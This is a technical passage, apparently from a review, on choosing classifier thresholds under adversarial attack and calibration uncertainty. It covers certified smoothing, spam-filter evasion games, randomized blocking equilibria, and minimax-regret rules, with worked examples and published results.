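where $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. Xin and colleagues let $p_B$ be the probability of the most likely *costly* error instead. If the correct class has a probability of 0.70, a harmless confusion 0.25 and a costly one 0.05, then with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius grows from 0.30 to 0.54. In practice they estimate a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for each costly class, then report this radius or the standard one, whichever is larger.

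Their training method, Margin-CS, tries to enlarge the radius of images whose radius is still below a target, with separate targets for sensitive and ordinary images. They compared it with four smoothing methods that ignore costs (Gaussian, SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and MACER) and with versions of the first three that give sensitive images more weight. The datasets included CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, Imagenette, which has larger ones, and HAM10k, which has images of skin lesions. These are the shares of sensitive test images with a certified radius above 0.5:

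| Test | Best method ignoring costs | Best reweighted method | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all errors on one class | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one specific error | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Imagenette, all errors on one class | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| Imagenette, one specific error | 90.2% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| HAM10k, malignant or benign | 21.1% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

Margin-CS had the highest figure in every test, with little or no loss of overall accuracy, but reweighting alone accounts for almost all of the gain in the first row. Xin and colleagues also compared Margin-CS with Zhang and Evans' older method on CIFAR-10, at the smaller distance of 0.25. The certified shares for one specific error were close, at 93.5% and 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% with Margin-CS and only 61.2% with the older method. All the smoothing methods failed at distances beyond about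 1.5.

For a system that only blocks or allows, the new radius is no larger than the old one because each input has only one possible error, so any gain has to come from training. The skin-lesion test also has only two possible answers. Xin and colleagues set the cost of missing a malignant lesion at ten times that of a false alarm, which implies flagging a lesion when its probability of malignancy exceeds 1/11. But the smoothed classifier still returns the majority answer instead of applying that threshold, and it found only 41.3% of malignant lesions even without an attack.

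The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 17% of the test images were malignant. At that rate, the classifier's errors on unaltered images cost about 1.1 per image, whereas calling every lesion malignant would cost about 0.83. Margin-CS is the best of the methods tested, but at these costs it is worse than using no model. Thresholding a calibrated, smoothed score at 1/11, with Kumar and colleagues' certificate, would fit the costs better.

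### Changes that a certificate does not cover

A certificate covers every change within a certain distance. It limits $B$ only if that distance includes every change in the attacker's budget, meaning every change that preserves the harm, and often it doesn't. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can alter most of its pixels by a large amount. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that such distances are a poor measure of how similar two images look.

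Text is harder still, because an attacker can change nearly every word of a phishing email, by rewording or translating it, without changing what it asks the victim to do. If the model represents words as vectors, the new version can be far outside the certified radius of the old one. A cap on each feature is no better, since $m$ is then close to the total number of features.

Conversely, a tiny edit, such as deleting the word "not" or changing one digit of an account number, can make a harmless message harmful. If a certificate guarantees the same decision for both versions, that decision must be wrong for one of them.

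### Training and deciding for the worst case

Another approach is to plan for the worst case when training the model or choosing the action. *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) treats training as a game. The learner chooses predictions to minimise the expected cost given by a cost matrix, and an imaginary opponent chooses labels to maximise it. The opponent's labels must match certain statistics of the training data.

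Without any data, the screening system could guarantee an expected cost of 0.95 per input by blocking 95% of inputs at random. A harmful input would then cost 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 on average, and a harmless one 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Training data restrict the opponent's choices, which allows better guarantees. The method has the advantage of minimising the actual cost as a convex problem, whereas most cost-sensitive training minimises a more convenient substitute. But the opponent represents uncertainty about the training data rather than someone who alters inputs later, so the method does not limit $B$. Zhang and Evans add that it was designed for linear classifiers and provides no certificate.

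Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, apply the worst case to the decision itself. They divide the inputs into ordinary variables $x$ and variables $a$ that might shift by up to $\epsilon$, such as a patient's cholesterol reading. The best decision is then the one with the highest utility $U_d$ after the most damaging shift:

$$d^* = \arg\max_d\ \min_{\|a'-a\|\le\epsilon} U_d(x, a').$$

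They prove that planning for larger shifts can only lower the utility that a decision guarantees. They also use the rule to choose which data to collect next, favouring the observation that should most reduce uncertainty about the robust decision. In a simulation with three possible decisions and 5,000 perturbed samples, this method beat five alternatives on average and in the worst cases. On unperturbed data, a method that ignored perturbations was more accurate. On real osteoarthritis records, used to decide when to schedule a follow-up, the robust method generally matched or beat the others but did worse when $\epsilon$ was very large, because it became too pessimistic.

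The approach requires someone to name the variables that can shift and estimate by how much. This is easier for a blood test than for an email. The approach also assumes the worst case for every input, however rare attacks are.

### Lowering the threshold by the budget

If the operator can't reduce $B$ any further, they can lower the threshold by $B$ in log-odds. This catches every input with a true risk above $t^*$ whose score was correct before the attack, because the attack can't lower that score by more than $B$. With $t^* = 0.05$ and $B = 2.5$, the new threshold is −2.94 − 2.5 = −5.44 in log-odds, or a probability of about 0.004. Harikumar and colleagues' rule gives almost the same threshold if its possible shifts consist of all the alterations within the budget.

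With the lower threshold, the operator also blocks every unaltered input with a score between 0.004 and 0.05. Of 1,000 unaltered inputs with a score of 0.01, ten are harmful. Allowing them all costs 190 and blocking them all costs 990, so the lower threshold adds 800. Each altered harmful input that it catches saves 19. The operator therefore needs to catch at least 43 of those for every 1,000 of these unaltered inputs to reduce the total cost.

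The required share of altered inputs depends on the score and on whether the attacker alters all inputs of a kind or only the harmful ones. In the middle column below, we also assume that each alteration lowers the input's log-odds by the full 2.5.

| Score | Altered share needed if the attacker alters all inputs of a kind | Altered share needed if all altered inputs are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 85% | 4.5% |
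| 0.01 | 40% | 4.0% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 3.1% |
| 0.03 | 8% | 2.1% |

Lowering the threshold by the full budget is therefore rarely worthwhile for the lowest scores unless a large share of traffic there is hostile. A smaller reduction, to 0.02 or 0.03, is worthwhile at much lower rates of attack, although it misses some altered inputs. Reducing $B$ with other defences also makes this one more worthwhile, because the threshold doesn't have to fall as far. If capping or smoothing cuts the budget from 2.5 to 1, a threshold of 0.019 is low enough to catch every altered input that the system should block.

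## How attackers and defenders adapt to each other

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if enough of the traffic is hostile, but the hostile share isn't fixed. Attackers send more when their inputs get through and give up when the system blocks them. The probability of harm therefore depends partly on the decision rule, so if an operator measures it and then changes the rule, it will change too.

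### A screening game

Suppose the screening system receives 950 harmless inputs that look ambiguous, and attackers can send harmful inputs that look exactly the same. As before, a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 19 and the threshold is 0.05.

If attackers send fewer than 50 of the 1,000 inputs, less than 5% are harmful and the system should allow everything. Attacking is then worthwhile, so more attackers join. If they send more than 50, the system should block everything, and attackers leave. The situation is stable only when exactly 50 inputs are harmful. The true risk then equals the 5% threshold, and both actions have the same expected cost per input: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for blocking and 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 for allowing.

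At that point the system can block any fraction of these inputs without changing its own expected cost, but only one fraction keeps the number of attacks steady. Let an attacker gain $G$ when an input gets through and lose $L$ when the system blocks it, for example because the attacker loses an account. If the system blocks with probability $b$, the attacker's expected payoff is $(1-b)G - bL$, which is zero when

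$$b = \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With less blocking, more attackers would join, and with more blocking they would leave. The two sides are then in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Here are the results for an attacker who gains 4 from each success:

| Attacker's loss from a block, $L$ | Blocking rate | Harmful share | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
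|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 760 | 10 | 950 |
| 16 | 20% | 5% | 190 | 40 | 950 |

Making the penalty 16 times harsher lets the system block less often, which helps harmless users, but it does not reduce the number of attacks, and four times as many harmful inputs get through. If attackers lose nothing when they are blocked, because new accounts are free, the system has to block every ambiguous input.

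The total cost of 950 equals the cost of blocking all the harmless inputs. The system could lower it by committing to always block slightly more than 80% of these inputs, whatever the true risk. If attackers know this, attacking loses money and they stay away. The cost falls to about 760, or to about 190 when $L$ is 16, so a harsher penalty does help an operator who can commit. But once the attackers have gone, every block is a false alarm, and the cost-sensitive rule recommends allowing everything, which would bring the attackers back.

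The harmful share settles at 5% only if at least 50 people want to attack when the system blocks nothing, and they can start or stop attacking freely. If there are only 30 potential attackers, 3.1% of inputs are harmful, the system allows every input at a cost of 570, and $L$ has no effect. If attackers' payoffs differ, the 50 with the highest ratio of gain to loss attack, and the system blocks at the rate that makes the 50th break even.

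If attackers pay a cost $F$ on every attempt, in addition to the penalty for getting caught, the blocking rate becomes $(G-F)/(G+L)$. The harmful share stays at 5% as long as $F$ is below $G$. Once $F$ exceeds $G$, nobody attacks.

### The cheapest disguise and the best response

Attackers usually have to alter an input to make it look ambiguous, which takes effort. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes this effort in a game between a spammer and a cost-sensitive naive Bayes filter. The filter's operator gained 1 for a correct decision, lost 1 for a miss, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for a false alarm. With a false-alarm loss of 10, the threshold formula gives 11/13, so the filter blocks a message only if its probability of being spam is above about 0.85. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.998. False alarms are the worse error here, whereas misses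 are worse in the screening system.

The filter is trained first, on untampered mail. The spammer, who knows the filter exactly, then looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message's log-odds of being spam down to the threshold. Suppose the log-odds have to fall by 3.0. Each added word costs 1 and lowers them by 0.8, while replacing "free" with a synonym costs 2 and lowers them by 2.5. Four added words would be enough at a cost of 4, but the synonym and one added word are enough at a cost of 3. If getting through is worth only 2 to the spammer, the spammer sends the message unaltered.

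This search over thousands of possible changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient exact solution method. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to small steps and solve the rounded problem by dynamic programming. When spammers can only add words and every word has the same cost, they start with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate email.

In the last move, the filter works out what the spammer's changes have done to the mail. The harmless messages are the same as before. The probability that a harmful message arrives in the form $x'$ is now

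$$P_A(x' \mid \text{harmful}) = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{harmful}) \times P(\text{the attacker turns } x \text{ into } x').$$

In this game the last factor is always 0 or 1, because the filter can compute exactly what the spammer would do with each message, including leaving it unchanged. The filter puts the new probability into Bayes' theorem and applies the same cost rule.

In the earlier example of 9,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless emails, spammers removed a formatting quirk from all their messages. A filter designed for this attack treats all 9,000 harmful emails as lacking the quirk, including the 9 that never had it. It therefore blocks every email without the quirk and allows every email with it. Its total cost is 1,000, all from false alarms, compared with 172,000 for the filter that doesn't account for the attack. This is even lower than the original filter's cost of 1,171 before the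 attack, because only harmless emails now have the quirk.

### Results on spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two collections of email. One came from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Each success was worth 20 to the spammer, enough to pay for up to 20 added words, 20 synonyms or 200 added characters. These are the errors when a false alarm cost 10:

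| Attack | Ordinary filter: misses | Ordinary filter: false alarms | Adversary-aware filter: misses | Adversary-aware filter: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed in untampered mail. It also made no false alarms in that test because, as in the example with the quirk, a spammer would rarely leave an obvious advertisement undisguised. A message that looks like one is therefore more likely to be legitimate.

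These are best-case results, because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's design assumed. That spammer makes only the changes needed to get past the filter, so undoing any one of them would put the message back above the threshold. The filter uses this property to narrow its search for possible original messages. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would break the pattern and could probably evade the filter.

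Dalvi and colleagues also tested repeated rounds, in which the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the latest filter and attacked the copy, and the defender then adapted. The adversary-aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the contest never stabilized. The innocent words that spammers used became common in spam and stopped helping. The spammers switched to other words, the first set began to look innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

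The quirk would produce the same cycle, because spammers have a reason to put it back once its presence identifies harmless mail. If they can add and remove it freely, blocking all the mail ends the cycle. This causes 2,000 false alarms, but it is worthwhile when most of the mail is spam.

### Attackers whose costs are unknown

The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the whole filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues concede that neither side is likely to know everything, but think that each can usually make a rough guess about the other. Rios Insua and colleagues object that attackers in security problems try to hide this information.

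Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, treats the attacker's choice as one more uncertain event. The defender puts a probability distribution on whatever determines the attack and works out how likely each attack is. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, apply this to the spam game in four steps:

1. Draw a possible attacker at random, with a gain from success, a cost per changed word, an attitude to risk and a belief about how likely the filter is to block each version of the message.
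2. Work out which change, if any, would be best for that attacker.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each change comes out best.
4. Use these frequencies as the last factor in the formula for $P_A$, in place of the zeros and ones.

If 700 of 1,000 simulated attackers would turn message $x$ into $x'$, the filter gives that possibility a weight of 0.7.

In the quirk example, this makes the defender more cautious. Suppose the defender thinks that 1% of spammers would leave the quirk in. The defender then expects about 90 harmful messages with the quirk for every 1,000 harmless ones. That is a risk of 8%, above the 5% threshold, so the filter blocks mail with the quirk. If every spammer has removed the quirk, blocking this mail causes 1,000 avoidable false alarms, but it also stops any spammers who put the quirk back.

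The attacker's belief about the filter is the hardest part to model. It depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks the attacker expects, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information. In their experiments, they centre the attacker's belief on the defender's probability that the message is spam and choose how widely the belief can vary around it.

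They tested the method on 4,601 emails, each represented by the presence or absence of 54 words, with a spammer who could add at most one word. According to Rios Insua and colleagues, this attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary cost-sensitive filter from 88.6% to 76.1%. The protected filter stayed above 90% on attacked mail, which was better than the ordinary filter did on clean mail. Adding a word had so little downside for the simulated spammer that it nearly always added one, so the protected filter could again treat undisguised messages as likely to be legitimate and raise fewer false alarms.

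In that test, the spammer's true gain and costs were the averages of the distributions that the defender had assumed. Naveiro and colleagues then varied the spammer's beliefs and compared their filter, which allowed for uncertainty about those beliefs, with one that treated the assumed beliefs as certain. When the assumption was nearly right, the two filters performed about equally, though allowing for too much uncertainty made the first one worse. When the assumption was far off, the first filter did better, with an accuracy above 87% in every variant.

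### Sampling the original input

The method is slow because the filter has to consider every original message that the attacker could have turned into the one it received, and simulate many attackers for each. With $n$ yes-or-no features and no limit on how many the attacker can change, there are $2^n$ possible originals. The method also needs a model of how often each message occurs, which naive Bayes supplies but many classifiers do not.

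Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, sample the possible original inputs instead of listing them. They use approximate Bayesian computation, a technique for when simulating a process is easier than calculating its probabilities. The system draws a candidate original and simulates what a randomly drawn attacker would do to it. It keeps the candidate only if the result is close enough to the input it received. After collecting enough candidates, it averages the classifier's probabilities of harm over them and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

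If nobody had a reason to alter an input, most of the surviving candidates resemble it, so the average stays close to the ordinary score. The average rises when attackers often produce the input as a disguise, because many of the candidates are then obviously harmful originals.

All this simulation happens after an input arrives, which delays the decision. For large problems, Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate attacks during training instead, to make the classifier itself robust to them.

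### Why optimal defenders randomise

Once adversarial risk analysis has assigned probabilities to the attacks, the best action for each input is usually unique, and the filter always takes it. Randomising can't lower the expected cost against an attacker whose behaviour is fixed. But an attacker who can test a fixed rule will eventually find the most profitable input it allows.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study a game in which the attacker and defender can keep adjusting to each other. In most cases, the game has no equilibrium in which each side makes one fixed choice, because the attacker can avoid a fixed rule and the defender can block a fixed input. Both must therefore randomise in equilibrium, as in the older inspection games between a customs officer and a smuggler.

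In their game, an attacker chooses any input $v$ and receives a reward $R(v)$, minus a penalty $c_d$ if the defender catches the attack. Normal users' inputs come from a fixed distribution that both sides know. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms.

All the inputs an attacker is willing to use at equilibrium must have the same expected payoff, so the more rewarding ones need a higher probability of detection. Suppose three kinds of malicious apps bring rewards of 2, 5 and 8, getting caught subtracts 10 from the payoff, and the attacker's equilibrium payoff is 2. The detection probabilities are then 0, 0.3 and 0.6, since the expected penalties of 0, 3 and 6 reduce each payoff to 2. The defender can achieve this with threshold rules on the reward, by blocking the top two kinds 30% of the time, only the top kind another 30%, and nothing the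 remaining 40%.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender never needs anything more complicated than a random choice among such thresholds, which makes the problem much smaller. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the number of ways to divide them into "block" and "allow" has more than 300 digits, but there are at most 1,025 thresholds to consider.

The attacker imitates normal users, but only within the most rewarding inputs. The defender is willing to randomise at an input only if the odds that it is an attack equal the cost of a false alarm divided by $c_d$. This ratio is the game's threshold expressed as odds, and the attack odds settle there just as the harmful share settled at $t^*$ in the screening game. Among these inputs, attackers therefore have to send the most attacks where normal traffic is heaviest.

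The assumption about rewards limits where this result applies. Dritsoula and colleagues say it suits fake news or malicious apps, which can earn money before anyone catches them, but not spam, because a blocked email earns nothing. They also assume that getting caught costs the same for every attack and that both sides know all the payoffs.

### Thresholds on the blocking probability

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removes several of these restrictions. An attacker of type $i$ gains $G_i(v)$ if input $v$ gets through and loses $L_i(v)$ otherwise, and both amounts can vary with the input. The defender knows how likely each type is but not which one is attacking. Unlike adversarial risk analysis, the model still assumes that both sides know the possible types and their payoffs.

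Suppose the defender wants to hold the average payoff of type $i$ to at most $w_i$. With a blocking probability $\pi(v)$, this requires

$$(1-\pi(v))\,G_i(v) - \pi(v)\,L_i(v) \le w_i,$$

and the lowest blocking probability that achieves it for every type is

$$\pi(v) = \max\left(0,\ \max_i \frac{G_i(v)-w_i}{G_i(v)+L_i(v)}\right).$$

Any lower probability would let some type earn more, and any higher one would add false alarms without any benefit. With one type and $w = 0$, the formula gives $G/(G+L)$, as in the screening game, where new attackers join until the payoff falls to zero. Roussillon and Loiseau instead fix the share of inputs that are attacks. The best $w$ can then be positive, because pushing the attacker's payoff down further may cause too many false alarms. Since the share is fixed, even the strictest rule would not deter these attackers, so the defender gains nothing by committing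 to a rule in advance.

To carry out the strategy, the defender computes $\pi(v)$, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and blocks the input if $\pi(v)$ is at least that number. Like the Bayesian rule, this is a threshold rule, but its score depends on what the attacker could gain from the input and can be high for an input that has never appeared in an attack. The frequency of attacks and the distribution of normal traffic affect the score only through the choice of $w_i$.

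The defender therefore needs to find only one number per type, however many features the inputs have. Roussillon and Loiseau show how to estimate these numbers from labelled examples without first estimating the distribution of normal traffic. The probability of finding an exactly optimal strategy approaches one exponentially as the sample grows, although the rate can be very low for some problems.

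They illustrate the strategy with 284,807 card payments from 2013, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They replace the recorded fraud with an attacker who can choose any amount, gains that amount if the payment goes through and loses nothing otherwise. The bank then blocks a payment of amount $A$ with probability $1 - w/A$, or zero if $A$ is below $w$. When a false alarm costs 0.6% of the payment, the bank blocks about 90% of €700 payments, which implies a $w$ of about €70. It accepts all payments up to that amount and blocks half of €140 payments. When a false alarm costs 7.4%, it blocks only about 10% of €700 payments.

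At equilibrium, the odds of fraud at any partly blocked amount equal the relative cost of a false alarm, so in the first case only about 0.6% of the €700 payments are fraudulent, yet the bank refuses most payments of that amount. Roussillon and Loiseau do not offer this as a rule for real banks. Their example ignores every recorded feature except the amount, which a fraudster can choose freely. A feature that fraudsters cannot easily imitate would let the bank identify many of the legitimate payments and refuse far fewer of them.

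## Choosing a threshold when the probabilities may be wrong

Even without attackers, every model is somewhat miscalibrated, and the operator often knows only roughly by how much. Suppose the operator knows that $c(s)$, the actual frequency of harm among inputs with score $s$, is within $\alpha$ of $s$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, between 2% and 6% of the inputs with a score of 0.04 are harmful. The screening system should allow these inputs if the actual frequency is 2% and block them if it is 6%.

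One way to decide is to plan for the worst case. The operator can choose the action with the lowest worst-case cost, a criterion called minimax cost, or the action with the lowest worst-case regret, called minimax regret. Here the two criteria disagree:

| | 2% harmful | 6% harmful | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of blocking | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Cost of allowing | 0.38 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
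| Regret from blocking | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Regret from allowing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Minimax cost favours blocking and minimax regret favours allowing.

### How each criterion moves the threshold

Blocking costs most when harm is as rare as possible, and allowing costs most when harm is as common as possible. Under minimax cost, the system therefore blocks when

$$1-(s-\alpha) \le 19\,(s+\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge \frac{1-18\alpha}{20}.$$

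With $\alpha = 0.02$, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.032. The formula holds for $\alpha$ up to about 0.026. Above that, the lowest possible frequency at the threshold is zero, and the threshold becomes $1/19 - \alpha$. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1/19, or about 0.053, the system blocks everything.

For minimax regret, let the frequency of harm lie anywhere between $l$ and $u$, with $t^*$ somewhere in between. Allowing has a worst-case regret of $K(u-t^*)$ and blocking has one of $K(t^*-l)$. Blocking is the better choice when

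$$\frac{l+u}{2} \ge t^*.$$

The system therefore only has to compare the midpoint of the interval with the usual threshold. If the interval runs from $s-\alpha$ to $s+\alpha$, the midpoint is $s$ and the threshold stays at 0.05. The system doesn't need to lean further towards blocking, because $t^*$ already accounts for a miss being 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The regret from a wrong decision is $K$ times the distance between the true probability and $t^*$, so equal distances on either side of $t^*$ give equal regret.

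The balance fails when the interval reaches zero, because a frequency cannot be negative. For scores below $\alpha$, the interval runs from 0 to $s+\alpha$ and its midpoint is $(s+\alpha)/2$. This reaches $t^*$ when

$$s = 2t^* - \alpha,$$

which becomes the new threshold once $\alpha$ exceeds $t^*$. With $\alpha = 0.08$, it is 0.02. At that score the frequency of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, and 0.05 is exactly halfway. With $\alpha = 0.10$ the threshold is zero, and the system blocks everything.

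| $\alpha$ | Threshold, minimax cost | Threshold, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | block everything | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | block everything | block everything |

The reverse happens for thresholds near 1. If a spam filter's threshold is 0.998, an $\alpha$ of 0.004 is enough to raise it to 1.

Minimax regret is usually a more sensible criterion for screening than minimax cost. Minimax cost compares blocking when 2% of inputs are harmful with allowing when 6% are, although the actual rate is the same whichever action the operator chooses. Minimax cost suits an operator who must keep total losses below a fixed limit, whatever their cause.

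Both rules take one fixed action at each score, but randomising between the actions can lower the worst-case regret further. At a score of 0.05 with $\alpha = 0.02$, either action has a worst-case regret of 0.4, but blocking a random half of the inputs reduces it to 0.2.

A little data can help more than randomising. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) considers a clinician who knows nothing about a patient's probability of illness. With a threshold of one half, always choosing the same treatment has a maximum regret of 1/2. Uninformative data, used as a coin flip, reduce it to 1/4, and following one observed outcome reduces it to 1/16. But with a threshold below about 0.17, always taking the cautious action has a lower maximum regret than following one observed outcome. In the screening system, blocking everything would have a maximum regret of 1, compared with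 4.5 for following one observed outcome.

### Bounds on the largest error and on the average error

Rothblum and Yona prove a general version of the minimax-regret result. They measure regret against the best fixed threshold for the same scores, and assume nothing about the inputs except a limit on the calibration error. If the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap at any score, is at most $\alpha$, the best threshold is

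$$\hat t_{\text{MCE}} = \begin{cases} 0 & t^* \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t^*-\alpha & \alpha/2 \le t^* \le \alpha \\ t^* & \alpha \le t^* \le 1-\alpha \\ 2t^*-(1-\alpha) & 1-\alpha \le t^* \le 1-\alpha/2 \\ 1 & t^* \ge 1-\alpha/2. \end{cases}$$

If only the expected calibration error (ECE) is at most $\alpha$, then for a model with finely spaced scores it is

$$\hat t_{\text{ECE}} = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ 1+\alpha-\alpha/t^*\right) & t^* < \alpha \\ t^* & \alpha < t^* < 1-\alpha \\ \min\left(1,\ \alpha t^*/(1-t^*)\right) & t^* > 1-\alpha. \end{cases}$$

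The proof shows that the worst-case model gives every input the same score when the MCE is limited, and uses at most two scores when the ECE is limited.

The ECE version's threshold changes much more abruptly, falling from 0.05 to zero in the screening system as $\alpha$ rises from 0.050 to 0.053. An average error can be concentrated in a small group, so an ECE of 1/19 could mean that one input in 19 is certainly harmful but scores near zero. Allowing that group would cost an average of 1 per input across all inputs, which is the most that blocking everything could cost.

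Rothblum and Yona motivate their rule with the same cost ratio of 19 to 1 and a patient whose predicted risk is 0.04. They suggest treating the patient as the natural hedge, because underestimating the risk would be much worse than overestimating it. Their theorem supports this only if the MCE could be at least 0.06, or the ECE just over 0.05. If the possible errors are smaller, the threshold stays above 0.04 and the rule leaves the patient untreated.

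### Tests on patients with brain injuries

Rothblum and Yona tested the thresholds on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients to predict these deaths. The model was well calibrated on the other 20%, with an AUC of about 0.8, and was useful at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4.

They then repeated the split 100 times, setting $\alpha$ to the error they measured on the test patients. The ECE threshold slightly increased net benefit, while the MCE threshold often reduced it. The largest calibration gap tended to be at high predicted risks, because few patients had them. The MCE rule applied that gap at low thresholds too, where the model had been useful. An operator would have to guess $\alpha$ in advance, so the experiment favoured both rules.

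In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of patients used for training from 20% to 80%, with assumed errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They averaged the net benefit over thresholds from 0 to 1. The cautious threshold helped when the training set was small. With more training data the model improved, and assuming a large error then lost much of the benefit.

Rothblum and Yona also present the rule as a way to protect subgroups for which a model may be badly calibrated. To test this, they trained a model on the whole dataset without the variable that recorded hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia than for other patients, and at some thresholds using it was worse for them than using no model. The ECE threshold with $\alpha = 0.2$ effectively eliminated this harm.

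That result follows partly from the formula. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the cautious rule is to treat everyone when $t^*$ is below 1/6 and no one when it is above 5/6. A model is harmful when it does worse than one of these two policies, and at extreme thresholds the cautious rule is identical to one of them. The training data also included patients with hypoxia, so the test was less demanding than applying the model to a new population.

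### When to trust a partly calibrated score

A limit on the error at every score is a strong requirement. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that certain averages are correct. For a model with one score, each such condition has the form

$$\text{average of } h(s)\,(c(s)-s) = 0,$$

where $h$ is a test function chosen in advance. If $h$ is 1 everywhere, for example, the condition means that the average score equals the overall frequency of harm.

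Many calibration curves can pass the same tests. The paper's rule maximizes the lowest expected utility across all of these curves. With every possible test, the only curve left is $c(s) = s$, so the rule uses the scores as true probabilities. The rule ignores the scores when there are no tests, and selects the action with the best worst-case outcome.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the robust rule can be found in two steps. The first is to find the possible calibration curve under which even someone who knew the curve would do worst. The second is to choose the best action for each score, given the frequency of harm that this curve assigns to it.

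Suppose an operator has recalibrated the scores in bins, so that only the average in each bin is correct. One bin runs from 0.03 to 0.07 and averages 0.04. In the worst case, the true frequency is 0.04 at every score in the bin, so the robust rule allows the whole bin, even inputs scored 0.07. If the operator splits the bin at 0.05 and recalibrates both halves, the robust rule becomes the same as the ordinary one.

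The split works because it produces decision calibration. This means that among the inputs we would allow if we treated the scores as true probabilities, the average score equals the fraction that are harmful, and the same holds among the inputs we would block. Kiyani and colleagues prove that treating the scores as true probabilities then gives the best worst-case utility of any rule based on them.

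To see why, suppose the system allows 1,000 inputs, of which 900 have a score of 0.01 and 100 have a score of 0.04. Decision calibration means that 13 of them are harmful. Allowing them all costs 13 × 19 = 247, whichever scores those 13 have. Another rule might cost less under some true probabilities, but the scores might be exactly right, and then no other rule can cost less.

If the only assumption is that each predicted probability is off by at most 0.02, minimizing the worst-case cost lowers the threshold to 0.032, because harm could be more common than predicted at every allowed score at once. Decision calibration rules this out, since any excess harm at one allowed score must be offset by a shortfall at another.

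However, it guarantees the cost of trusting the scores, not a low regret. If 12 of the 13 harmful inputs have a score of 0.04, blocking every input with that score would reduce the total cost from 247 to 107. The operator cannot discover this from the two averages.

In practice the averages will be slightly off. If each condition fails by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as an average over all inputs, trusting the scores gives a worst-case utility within $mL\varepsilon$ of the best possible, where $m$ is the number of actions and $L$ is the most that any action's expected cost changes per unit of probability. For the screening system with $\varepsilon = 0.002$, this limit is 2 × 19 × 0.002 = 0.076 per input. Using the separate slopes of 19 for allowing and 1 for blocking gives a tighter limit of $K\varepsilon$ = (19 + 1) × 0.002 = 0.04.

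A model can satisfy the conditions for several users with different costs if it has two correct averages for each user. If the users are unknown, the calibration decision loss is a stricter measure. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it as the most a user could lose by trusting the scores in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that also limits losses in later decisions and that an evaluator can estimate accurately from a small sample.

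### The price of robustness in two regression tasks

When a model isn't decision calibrated, its training may still guarantee a weaker property. If a neural network has a linear final layer and training has minimised squared error, the network's errors average to zero when weighted by its own predictions. Kiyani and colleagues derived a robust rule from this one condition and tested it on two datasets.

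In one, a network predicted daily demand for shared bicycles, and the rule chose a low, normal or high level of capacity. In the other, it predicted Californian house values and the rule chose how much to invest. The researchers compared trusting the prediction with the robust rule on ordinary test data, then on outcomes altered to be as bad as possible for each rule. These are the average utilities, where higher is better:

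| Test outcomes | Bicycles: trust | Bicycles: robust | Houses: trust | Houses: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst for trusting the prediction | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

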